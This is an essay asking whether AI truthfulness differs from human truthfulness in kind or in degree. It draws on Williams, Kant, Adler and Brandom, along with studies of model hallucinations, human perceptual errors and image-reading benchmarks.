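# Does AI truthfulness differ from human truthfulness in kind or only in degree?

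## What truthfulness is, and how to tell a difference of kind from one of degree

Truthfulness is the disposition to say what is true as far as one can tell. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a virtue of persons. Whether a machine could have it had little practical importance until language models came into general use, because earlier machines made hardly any statements of their own. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that engineers train to predict text, and then train further to answer questions as an assistant. Many of its answers are correct, but some are plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations by engineers, that it states in the same confident tone.

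People also state falsehoods in good faith, as when they misread a sign, misremember a date or repeat a friend's mistake. A language model's truthfulness can therefore be compared with a person's, and the difference could be one of degree or of kind. A slow runner differs from a fast one in degree, while a stone differs from both in kind because it cannot run at all. If a language model is like the slow runner, training may well shrink the gap between it and a truthful person. If it is more like the stone, calling one model "more truthful" than another is only a figure of speech, even if a useful one. The answer may differ between the parts of truthfulness, of which there are at least two.

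### Accuracy and sincerity

The usual division comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) identified two virtues of truth: Accuracy, which aims at finding out the truth, and Sincerity, which aims at telling it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he took the concept of truth itself to be the same everywhere and always. That is a convenient starting point because it means a sentence on a screen is true or false by one standard, whoever or whatever produced it.

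For Williams, both virtues are qualities of people. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes his Accuracy as a disposition to take care, so a careful astronomer with a faulty telescope could have plenty of it and still be wrong. When psychologists and engineers score accuracy, they measure how well statements match the facts, regardless of the care behind them. This second meaning is better suited to comparing people and machines because it does not assume that a machine can take care. However, it leaves out care, which is part of how an answer comes about.

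Sincerity is saying what one believes, and not presenting as believed what one does not believe. It applies to assertions, the acts of putting a claim forward as true. An actor who confesses to murder on stage is not lying, and neither is someone who recites a poem or supposes something for the sake of argument. (Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion involves.)

Suppose the last train from a country station leaves at 22:40, and a stranger asks when it goes. Anna remembers an old timetable and says 22:10, which is wrong but honest. Ben remembers the same old timetable but wants to strand the stranger, so he says 22:40. His answer is true, though he meant it to be false. Carla has no idea when the train leaves. She guesses 22:40 because that sounds about right for a last train, but she says it as if she knew.

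Anna is sincere but inaccurate, and Ben is the reverse. Carla has no belief on the matter to contradict, but she is also insincere because she presents her guess as something she believes. "At a guess, 22:40" would have been sincere. An examiner who had only the answers and the timetable would rank Ben and Carla level with the stationmaster and put Anna last. More questions would help somewhat, because Carla would eventually guess wrong and Ben would give false answers whenever his information was correct. But a well-informed liar and an ill-informed honest person can both give a run of false answers, and the examiner could not tell them apart by scoring accuracy.

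### Truth and truthfulness

Two centuries before Williams, Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between the truth of what a person says and the person's truthfulness in saying it. In *On the miscarriage of all philosophical trials in theodicy* (1791), he held that nobody can guarantee that what they say is true, because anyone's judgement may be mistaken. But he thought everyone can and must answer for their truthfulness, because a speaker is directly aware of whether he believes something or is only pretending to.

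Kant's essay is officially about defending God's justice against the evils in the world. Wood (2026), in *Theodicy and Honesty*, argues that its real subject was sincerity, because the Prussian authorities were then threatening to dismiss clergy and professors who departed from Lutheran doctrine. Kant's model of a sincere man is the biblical Job, who says what he thinks about his sufferings while his friends say what they suppose God would like to hear. Kant prefers Job for his honesty, whatever the merits of his theology. As Wood explains it, a person's belief can always turn out not to match the facts, but in conscience the person compares what they declare with what they are aware of thinking. Kant likens conscience to a final court of appeal.

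Ben fails by that standard. Kant's 1797 essay on a supposed right to lie, in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*, defines a lie as an intentionally false declaration. One could quibble that Ben's declaration was not false, but he knew that he did not believe it, and on Kant's account of sincerity that is enough for him to fail.

In a footnote reproduced in *Sincerity and Kant's Inner Religion* (Tutt, 2010), Kant distinguishes sincerity in this sense from candour, which is telling the whole truth one knows. He did not expect to find candour in human nature. He demanded only that whatever a person does say be truthful, so a speaker may keep quiet and remain sincere. A speaker may also state doctrines without vouching for them. Wood cites Kant's example of a clergyman who explains what his church teaches and does not lie as long as he does not present the teaching as his own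 conviction. By the same reasoning, a language model is not untruthful merely because it declines to answer or plays a character at the user's request.

The claim about immediate awareness is the weak point. Wood himself warns that people who make themselves the sole and infallible judges of what they sincerely think can become immune to criticism. How well people know their own minds is also an empirical question, which Kant could not settle by reflection alone. The distinction further assumes that the speaker has a belief, which the declaration either matches or misrepresents. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so a model's sincerity may be undefined even when its accuracy is easy to measure.

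### Degree, superficial kind and radical kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler worked out the vocabulary of degree and kind to ask how human beings differ from other animals. He presented it in lectures at the University of Chicago in 1966, which became the book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967).

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler's example, in a later chapter that The Great Ideas Online reprinted as *Intellect* (2020), is a pair of runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. One such property is enough, and finding more makes us surer that the difference is one of kind but doesn't make it bigger. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree, so, as Adler pointed out, a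 long list of traits that two things share to different degrees doesn't rule out a difference in kind. Defenders and critics of AI both tend to forget this.

Adler, in the lecture *The continuity of nature, part 1* (1966), added a test. An intermediate case is always possible between things that differ in degree, but never between things that differ in kind. The cases that happen to exist can mislead, because an intermediate may be possible but missing. If someone blacks out a few bands of a rainbow, the remaining colours look like separate kinds until the missing bands are restored. Adler called such differences in kind merely apparent. He read Darwin's account of species the same way, with extinction removing the varieties in between.

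Some real differences in kind rest on a difference of degree. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, yet the molecules are the same in all three and differ only in how they move. Adler called such a difference superficial, meaning that enough change in a quantity brings about the new quality, not that the difference is trivial. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a commentary from the RAND Corporation, restates the definition almost as a formula. Suppose x has a property P to a degree above some threshold N, and y has it to a degree below N. If this is sufficient to explain why x has some further property Q and y does not, then x and y differ superficially in kind with respect to Q.

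Two things differ radically in kind when one has a component the other lacks, so no threshold explains the difference. In the lecture *Man and machine, part 1* (1966), Adler said that humans differ from other animals only superficially if the brain is sufficient for conceptual thought, but radically if the brain is necessary and something immaterial is also required. He leaned towards the second view, but admitted in *Intellect* that he hesitated to offer any example of a radical difference from the rest of nature, since somebody would probably find a difference of degree underneath it.

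Economos reasonably thought the notion of a radical difference too loose. She argued that unless we restrict which properties count, every individual differs radically from every other just by being that individual. She also observed that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference in kind can be small. Her most interesting worry concerns cases where a concept does not apply. Physicists do not define temperature for a single molecule, so it does not lack temperature in the way that a cold stove lacks heat. The same problem arises when we ask whether a pocket calculator is sincere.

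In the lecture *Man and machine, part 2* (1966), Adler applied his scheme to the mathematician Alan Turing's idea of a machine that converses in typed English so well that an interrogator cannot tell it from a person. Adler said that building such a machine would refute the case for an immaterial component in humans. The machine would contain only material parts, so conversation could not require anything else, and the human difference would turn out to be superficial. Repeated failure would be some evidence for an immaterial component but could never settle the issue, because people could always blame the technology. Adler also ruled out machines that merely execute a program. A serious candidate would have to learn from experience and be capable of errors that mechanical defects do not wholly explain.

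Language models fit that description rather well, hallucinations included, but it does not follow that they are truthful. Adler's test used conversation as evidence of conceptual thought. The rules of Turing's game allow the hidden players to say anything that will keep the interrogator uncertain, so a machine could win by lying throughout.

For truthfulness, the missing component might be a sense organ or a record of where a piece of information came from, rather than an immaterial intellect. Engineers can add parts like these, so a difference that is radical in this modest sense may be temporary, whereas Adler's version would have been permanent had it existed.

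### Three questions

For truthfulness, the distinctions reduce to three questions to ask at each step between a fact and someone's statement about it.

1. Is there one scale on which both the person and the model have a place?
2. Could improvement close the gap without adding a new component?
3. Does the difference lie in the outputs, in the process that makes them, or in the speaker's social standing?

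A scale is often easy to find. If a person and a model answer the same hundred questions about capital cities, both can be placed on a scale by the share they get right. This establishes only a difference of degree in that share. The scale has to measure the property in dispute, and as the station example shows, a good scale for accuracy can be useless for sincerity. Scoring zero is also different from having no place on the scale. A person who has told only lies today scores zero for sincerity, whereas a stone can't be scored for sincerity at all.

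The question about improvement separates superficial from radical differences. If more data, a larger network or longer training would enable a model to do what people do, the difference was at most superficial. If the model would need a new component, such as a camera, the difference was radical. The answer is often provisional, because nobody can be sure in advance what scaling up will produce. Someone who had only ever seen ice would hardly have predicted that enough heat would turn it into steam.

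Adler also described how the same output can come from different processes. An aeroplane simulates the flight of a bird because it achieves the same result under the same laws of aerodynamics, but by different mechanics. He reserved the word "replication" for machines that also work in the same way as the original. The difference matters little to a passenger but a great deal to an engineer who must predict when the aeroplane will fail, since different mechanisms fail under different conditions. It matters for the same reason to anyone deciding how far to rely on a source of answers.

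Differences in social standing are a separate case. Suppose two women sign the same document with the same pen, and one of them is a notary. Only the notary's signature certifies anything, because the law gives it that effect, not the ink or the movement of her hand. This is a difference in kind by Adler's definition, yet a change in the rules could remove it overnight, while no improvement in the other woman's handwriting would.

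### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Engineers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next token, and a procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over many such steps, the weights come to encode a lot of information about the world, though not as a list of facts that anyone could look up.

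At this stage the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, engineers train it further on examples of good answers, then have it generate its own answers and reinforce the ones that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly.

When a user asks something, the network computes a probability for each possible first token of the reply. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers. Many current models generate long intermediate reasoning before the answer. Many products also let the model query a search engine, run code or open documents, and the results are added to the text from which the network predicts.

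Search makes it harder to say what counts as a new component. A model's weights alone contain nothing about a train that the railway rescheduled this morning, but the same weights with a search tool can yield the new time. The product therefore has a component that the network alone lacks. The two are different speakers, so anyone making a claim about what "AI" can truthfully say has to specify which one they mean.

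## The argument that people make things up too

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the standard method of training neural networks, thinks a language model's false statements should be called "confabulations" rather than "hallucinations". Psychologists use "confabulation" for a false account that someone gives without meaning to deceive, usually to fill a gap they haven't noticed. In a February 2026 StarTalk interview, *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* (transcribed by The Singju Post), he said that confabulating makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people".

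Hinton based this argument on how memory works. He said that the brain doesn't keep a file for each event. Instead, experience changes the strengths of the connections between neurons, and when someone is asked about a distant event, they use those connections to construct a plausible story, with some details right and some wrong. His example was John Dean, a Watergate witness who honestly misreported meetings that were on tape. Hinton argued that a language model also stores connection strengths rather than text or events, and that it also makes up its answers.

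Hinton sees a likeness in reasoning as well. He says that if you tell ten-year-olds that a boat carries a captain and 35 sheep, and then ask how old the captain is, many will say 35, because it is the only number given and a plausible age. Models sometimes fall for similar tricks. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a statistician's blog post, describes how its author, too, sometimes tries to "autocomplete" an answer by matching patterns more than by reasoning logically. He insists that he is still thinking when he does this, but only in a shallow way.

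Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further at a company event for developers in May 2025. He said he suspected that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways" (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). He also said that it depends on how you measure it.

### What follows from human error

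Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Truthful people sometimes state falsehoods in good faith.
2. Language models also state plausible falsehoods.
3. The same sort of process produces both, because people and models reconstruct their answers instead of looking them up in a stored record.

People draw two conclusions from this, often without separating them. The weaker is that fallibility alone cannot set machines apart from people. The stronger is that human and machine truthfulness differ only in degree.

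The weak conclusion follows from the first premise alone. If honest mistakes disqualified a speaker from being truthful, they would disqualify everyone, including Anna, who gave the wrong train time from memory. So anyone who argues that models can't be truthful because they hallucinate needs a further reason. But the conclusion doesn't show that models are truthful, since a speaker can make the same mistakes as truthful people without being truthful.

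A critic might object instead that models make too many mistakes, rather than that they make any. That is a reasonable complaint, but people make mistakes too, so the difference is one of degree. At most, it would be a superficial difference of kind in Adler's sense, and it would disappear if models made fewer errors.

The strong conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true because, as Adler pointed out, things that share many traits can still differ in kind. A sundial and a wristwatch both sometimes show the wrong time, but a sundial can't show the time at night. The third premise also gives limited support, because it covers only recall. Between recalling something and saying it, a person may notice that they are unsure, check a diary or decide to keep quiet. A model might do none of these things even if it recalled exactly as people do.

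To make the argument valid, its defender has to add a fourth premise, that people have no other property that matters for truthfulness and that models lack entirely. But this premise more or less states the strong conclusion, and the fact that people make mistakes is no evidence for the premise.

Hinton claims only that confabulation makes chatbots more like people, which leaves room for other differences between them. His argument works better as an inference that two systems that make the same mistakes probably work in similar ways. The strength of that inference depends on how similar the mistakes are in number and type.

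### Counting the errors

Amodei's claim is about how often people and models make things up. He offered it as a suspicion, and Business Today gives no questions, participants or scores to check it against. A fair test would ask people and models the same questions, with the same access to reference works and the same freedom to decline to answer. It would also have to specify which people, since geography teachers and their pupils would have very different error rates.

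Two studies counted errors by models but not by people, and the rates vary widely. *HalluScore* (2026) used Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. A Claude Sonnet model gave factually false answers to about 36% of them, while three other models exceeded 80%. Models made the fewest errors on plain knowledge questions, and questions with a false premise misled every model. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined real conversations with 25 models and found the highest hallucination rates for mathematics and dates (60% each), followed by questions about AI itself (42%).

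An overall error rate is the average of the error rates for each type of question, weighted by each type's share of the test. The mix of questions can therefore determine whether a model or a person has the lower overall rate, even if their error rates on each type stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model errs on 5% of plain questions and 60% of those with a false premise, while a person errs on 30% and 20%. If 10% of the questions have a false premise, the model's overall rate is 10.5% and the person's is 29%. If 70% do, the model's rate is 43.5% and the person's is 23%.

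The unit of counting also matters, because two systems with the same share of faulty answers can produce very different numbers of hallucinations. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers to questions about documents and found hallucinations in 12. ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's only 1.5. The sample included just 10 answers from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT, which is too few to rank the products.

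An error rate also doesn't show how easily a listener can catch the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, reports that hallucinations may be getting rarer while the remaining ones are harder to spot. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that models are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. If he is right, a lower error rate could make users worse off by leading them to stop checking.

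Even a perfect count would leave the question of kind open, since Ben and Carla could score as well as the stationmaster.

### Marcus and the pet chicken

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, attacked the inference from likeness in his early 2024 essay *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*. He had a personal reason to reply, because Hinton had used him as an example of human confabulation in a talk in Toronto. Marcus had described models as producing pastiche, and Hinton said Marcus was just making up how they work, since they store weights and not text.

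Marcus answered that pastiche was an analogy, and that models do sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text, as The New York Times showed in its lawsuit against OpenAI. This fairly corrects the third premise, which allows for no stored record. Hinton's example also stretches the word "confabulation". If a mistaken theory about neural networks counts, so does nearly any confident error, and under that definition it is unsurprising that people confabulate all the time.

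The first part of the main reply is that different mechanisms can cause the same error, so a model's false statement may not arise the way a person's does. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus lists some of the human causes: people lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. A model's true and false statements, by contrast, all come from one process of statistical reconstruction. This means we can't infer similar mechanisms from similar errors, but it does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ.

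Marcus also argued that people and large language models (LLMs) make different kinds of errors. "Humans rarely make things up wholesale, LLMs do," he wrote. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He said that he had never met a person who made up anything so outlandish, except as a joke. He suspected that the claim came from a mix-up with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

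His evidence is one striking case and his own experience, and the available counts are more mixed. *FactNet* (2026) tested older models on 2,000 facts with questions such as when Albert Einstein was born. Most of the false answers were near misses. Of all false answers, 34% confused related entities with similar names, 28% substituted another date, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24% gave a wrong number with the right unit. But a question about a birth date leaves little room for invention, so the study is weak evidence of how often models invent things when they write freely.

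In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) compared human errors with machine errors. They classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023, then sorted 620 false answers from two collections of model hallucinations into the same categories. Both groups contained many errors in which one name or number replaced another, such as Washington State for Oregon in the newspaper and the wrong former prime minister in a model's answer.

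Some errors were almost exclusively human. Japanese writers type a word by its sound and then choose the characters, so a journalist can pick the wrong one of two surnames pronounced "Honda". Such slips, together with wrong units and misplaced powers of ten, made up 49 of the 234 corrections but only one of the 620 model errors. The comparison is rough, because the people and the models did different tasks and one of the collections consisted of hallucinations that researchers had deliberately induced. Newspaper editors had also removed many human errors before anyone could count them.

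A few of the corrected errors were not close to the truth. One article said that somebody had imposed sanctions on the accounting firm Deloitte, when they had criticised its rival KPMG. That mistake still had a real event behind it, whereas Henrietta had nothing comparable, unless we count the other Gary's book. But by Marcus's explanation, the chicken also came from confusing two similar names. A person could mix up two Garys too, but would probably stop before making the claim about the chicken, because they would not remember anyone mentioning it.

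### When a different mechanism matters

The typing errors show that a different mechanism can visibly change a text without affecting the writer's truthfulness. Nobody would say that a journalist who types by sound has a different kind of truthfulness from one who writes by hand.

Other differences in mechanism do matter. Anna remembered a timetable, whereas Carla said what sounded right for a last train. If the old timetable had listed 21:55, Anna would have said 21:55, but Carla would still have said 22:40. Unlike Anna, Carla also had no basis for her answer, and she could have noticed that. A difference in mechanism matters for truthfulness if it affects what the speaker can tell, or whether the speaker's words depend on what they can tell. Differences that affect neither, like the typing, are irrelevant.

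By this test, a model sometimes resembles Anna. When it is asked for the capital of France, its answer depends on what people wrote in thousands of training texts. When it is asked about the pets of a minor public figure, there may be no text that settles the matter, so it produces something that merely fits, as Carla did. The computation is the same in both cases, as Marcus says, but that doesn't show much by itself, because our eyes also produce accurate sight and optical illusions by the same process.

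If models couldn't tell truth from falsehood at all, they would lack something that truthfulness requires, and the difference would be one of kind. Marcus claims that they can't, and that they never check their facts. "Never" is too strong for products that run a search before answering. Whether his claim is true of the network alone is an empirical question, and the chicken example isn't enough to settle it.

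### Seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a much fuller case for a difference of kind. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a situation to reaching a verdict, and match each with a stage in a language model. At every stage they find a "fault line", where the two processes differ even if the results look alike. The paper is a perspective article based on other people's research, and some of its seven claims are better supported than others.

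| Fault line | People, according to the paper | Models, according to the paper | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and a social situation | Start from text | Partly measured: models usually recognise sarcasm less well than people |
| Parsing | Perceive objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens | Description of the design, with examples of tokens that distort meaning |
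| Experience | Remember events and grasp basic physics and psychology | Associate words with words | Partly measured: models fail some tests of physical intuition and of tracking beliefs |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | Mostly argued |
| Causality | Reason about causes and alternatives | Rely on correlations | Partly measured: scores drop on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal questions |
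| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot do either | Human side measured, model side mostly argued |
| Value | Stake their identity and answer for errors | Predict the next token | Mostly argued |

The measured items are all shortfalls in performance. A model that recognises sarcasm less often than people do scores lower on the same scale, which is a difference of degree. A low score could mean that the model lacks the capacity or that it has a weak version of it. The paper acknowledges that models have improved at sarcasm, though it calls the gains fragile.

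Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that their thesis was never about scores. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged anything. They say that this condition doesn't depend on error rates and persists even when the answers are accurate. That protects the thesis from better models, but it also means that low scores can't support it, so the thesis has to rest on the argued claims.

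Most of those claims rest on a description of text generation as a random walk from one word to the next, guided only by probabilities. The paper infers that nothing inside the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones, only likely ones from unlikely ones. But the description doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. An observer could also describe Anna as having a high probability of saying "22:10" after the stranger's question, and the reason for that probability would be that she believes it. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether anything there plays a role similar to Anna's belief.

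The claim about metacognition has a similar weakness. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people can refrain from judging, whereas models must predict. A model must produce a next token, but the tokens can spell "I don't know". In *FactNet*, GPT-4o declined to answer 2.8% of the questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard such replies as phrases with no internal signal of doubt behind them. They may be right, but the fact that a model must output something doesn't establish that it lacks such a signal.

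The seven lines also differ in how much they matter for truthfulness. A distorted token causes a mistake, as a smudged sign does for a human reader, but the mistake has little to do with honesty. A lack of motives could even be an advantage, since people sometimes lie out of vanity or for money. Grounding, metacognition and value matter more, because they concern what evidence a speaker has, whether the speaker can tell when it is too little, and who is responsible for the result.

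According to the paper, a larger model would not close any of these gaps, and search tools only make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". If so, the difference is radical in the modest sense that the model lacks a component humans have. The claim about search is hard to accept as it stands. When Anna looks up the train before answering, she also relies on something outside her head, and her answer is better founded for it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would presumably say that she understands what a timetable is and believes what she reads there. But then the claimed difference lies in her understanding and belief, and a model's use of a search tool doesn't show that it lacks them.

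## Taking in the world: perception and training data

What people say about the world depends on what they have taken in. Anna, for example, had to read the timetable before she could remember it, correctly or not. An error at this stage carries over into people's statements, however honest they are. A language model also takes in information, but mostly from sentences that people wrote.

### Seeing as inference

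The eye receives small, flat images that are sharp only near the centre of gaze. Any image could come from many different scenes. A toy train close up, for example, can produce the same image as a real train far away. The brain therefore has to infer what is in the scene by combining the signal with expectations about what is likely. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz called this unconscious inference. Because people aren't aware of inferring anything, they tend to feel that they simply see what is in front of them.

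What people see also depends on what they are attending to. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed 192 people a 75-second film of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman carrying an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit spent five seconds walking through the players. The experiment had 16 versions with 12 viewers each. Some versions used an ordinary film and others overlaid half-transparent recordings, and the difficulty of the counting also varied.

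Overall, 46% of the viewers missed the woman, even when the experimenters asked directly whether they had seen her. With the ordinary film, a third missed her. A harder counting task raised the share who missed her from 36% to 55%. Among viewers following the white team, 73% missed the black gorilla, compared with 42% of those following the black team.

Simons and Chabris doubt that the viewers saw her and immediately forgot, because in an earlier experiment only 7% of viewers mentioned the umbrella woman when researchers stopped a similar film while she was still on screen. In another early version, people who watched without counting anything always noticed her.

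*Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998) reports a similar blindness outside the laboratory. An experimenter asked 15 pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and behind it the experimenter swapped places with one of the carriers. The replacement wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 cm and had a clearly different voice. Only seven pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else.

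Those seven were all about the experimenters' age, while the others were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look less closely at individuals from outside their own social group. They dressed the same two experimenters as construction workers and approached 12 young people, and only four noticed the swap. One woman who missed it explained that she had seen the experimenter only as a construction worker. The samples are small, but her remark illustrates how people can notice someone's category and miss the details.

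Such errors can make an honest person look like a liar. Discover's *If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight* discusses Conley, a police officer who was chasing a suspect through Boston on the night of a beating. If he was concentrating on the suspect, he could easily have missed the beating. Anyone who assumes he must have seen it will take his denial for a lie.

### Second looks and other witnesses

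People correct errors like these by getting more information. Sincerity doesn't correct them, because the speaker doesn't know about them. People can look again, though they may look only for what they missed the first time. Simons recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that viewers who were watching for the gorilla in his 2010 sequel to the gorilla film overlooked other unexpected events. People can also use another sense, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight.

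Other witnesses help most when their errors are independent. If each viewer independently had a 46% chance of missing the woman, two viewers would both miss her about 21% of the time and three about 10%. But in some conditions almost everyone missed her. Only 8% of people following the white team in the half-transparent film noticed the gorilla. Adding more viewers who were counting the same passes would have helped little there, but a bystander who wasn't counting would probably have noticed her.

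In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom uses a story by Wilfrid Sellars to describe how a careful observer responds to such corrections. John works in a tie shop. When the shop installs electric lighting, he calls some ties green that prove to be blue when he and others examine them in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" instead. He still feels inclined to call such a tie green, but he no longer endorses the claim that it is.

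### What a model takes in

Most of what a model takes in is its training text. The people who wrote it saw some of what they describe and learned the rest from other people. The model can't ask them what they meant or go and look at what they described. It also can't treat them as independent witnesses, because a thousand web pages may repeat the same mistake.

Many current models also take in images. Software typically cuts a picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes along with the text. Such a model can describe a photograph that nobody has described before, and its description depends on both the photograph and what people usually write about similar ones.

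Web search and other tools provide the third kind of intake, which can include current information. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes the company's new model as state of the art at browsing and computer use. This is OpenAI's own assessment, but it shows that models can no longer be described as sealed off from the present.

### How well models read images

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 picture puzzles that require hardly any language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle. Adults solved 94.1% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 49.7%. In a pilot study, it did worse than six-year-olds. On puzzles that involved counting blocks in three-dimensional arrangements, the best model got 20.5% right and people got all of them right, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers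 handle easily*.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,876 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6%, although a question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting. These figures overstate how often models misread ordinary pictures, because the researchers removed questions that models answered easily. People score perfectly by design, because a question was included only if three people, who could zoom in on the images, all answered it correctly.

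Some of the errors look human. One picture shows the nonsense word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble, the kind comics use for shouting. Four leading models read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. Like the woman who saw only a construction worker, they reported what usually belongs in such a scene. Other errors look less human. When asked to count the rings of a certain colour in a picture, the same models gave totals between 16 and 171, when the right answer was 106.

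The weakness seems to lie more in perception than in reasoning. *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that models reasoned well from text descriptions but failed when they had to extract the same sort of information from images. Chen and colleagues also suspect that putting a picture into words is a bottleneck, since people often solve such puzzles by tracing or marking the picture.

People and models can be scored on the same scale here, and newer models score higher. On *HumanSightBench*, Astra scored 65.6% overall, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 37.2%. Between the two models, the score for tracing lines rose from 28% to 84%, but the score for counting rose only from 10.7% to 27.5%. This looks like a difference of degree, though its size varies greatly by task.

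Consulting a second model may not help much, however. In an earlier round of tests, all eight models failed 16% of the questions on every attempt. That share is partly due to the questions being chosen for difficulty, but it suggests that models can miss the same things, like viewers who are all counting the same passes.

### The parrot and the observer

A correct answer about a picture may still not be a report. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot could be as reliable as a person, but Brandom thinks it isn't reporting anything. He thinks the same of a thermostat and of a piece of iron that rusts in some environments and not in others, though both also respond reliably to their surroundings.

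In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom argues that the parrot doesn't grasp how its words bear on other claims. A person who says "That's red" treats it as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" and as implying "That's coloured". The parrot does none of this, so its words mean nothing to it, though they may inform us. To report an observation, a speaker must therefore both respond reliably to things and know what follows from what they say.

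A model that has only ever processed text is almost the parrot's opposite. It can say that scarlet things are red and that a uniformly red ball isn't green, but it can't respond to a red ball. Brandom calls words "blind" if they are used to respond to things but have no role in reasoning, and "empty" if they have a role in reasoning but aren't used to respond to things. He says that neither is a genuine move in a language. On this view the text-only model fails too, because its words are empty. It does respond reliably to the text in front of it, since it can tell that a message is in French, but that text is a very small part of the world.

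An image-reading model has both abilities, at least outwardly. It responds to red in a photograph, with some errors, and it can draw the inferences. If we test only for these two behaviors, we will class the model with the person.

Some philosophers who draw on Brandom disagree. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, argues that models merely conform to regularities in how people use words, without following rules. Kublikowski (2025) uses Brandom's ideas of commitment and entitlement to defend human understanding as distinctive. Brandom does require a speaker to endorse a claim and take on a commitment by making it. But if models fail that requirement, giving them cameras wouldn't help, because the requirement concerns what it takes to make a claim rather than how a speaker gets information.

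### Second-hand knowledge and the colour of bananas

The argument from lack of contact holds that nothing ties a text-only model's sentences to the facts, because the model is trained only on text, whereas people learn what many words stand for by encountering the things themselves. This lack of contact is the first of the seven fault lines that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, and people often present it as a difference in kind.

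One reply is that most human knowledge is second-hand too. Few people who know that Antarctica is cold have been there. Second-hand information also depends on the facts: if France had a different capital, the training texts would name that one. The critic can respond that people can learn from hearsay only because they have experienced many other things directly.

People blind from birth are a good test because they have never seen colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they learn about colour only through communication. Yet many know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about what gives things their colours. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind and sighted adults judged similarities in meaning among visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically.

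Blind people's knowledge of colour has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* summarises research in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about bananas and stop signs, whose colours are natural or useful, than about objects whose colours serve no function. This is roughly what we would expect if people mention some colours more often than others, or give reasons for them.

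A blind woman who says that ripe bananas are yellow is no less truthful than a sighted one. Her lack of colour vision is a difference of kind in perception, but not in truthfulness about bananas. In Brandom's terms, "yellow" works for her like a theoretical word, such as "electron", which people apply only by inference. Her lack of colour vision matters when someone asks whether her shirt matches her trousers. To answer truthfully, she has to ask someone, rely on a label or admit that she doesn't know. A text-only model is in the same position when a user asks about the shirt they are wearing.

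Some people also fall in between. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* notes that about 8% of men of European descent have this condition. They confuse certain colours, such as red and brown, but have learned to name colours from the people around them. The truthfulness of what people say about colour does not change sharply at any point in this series.

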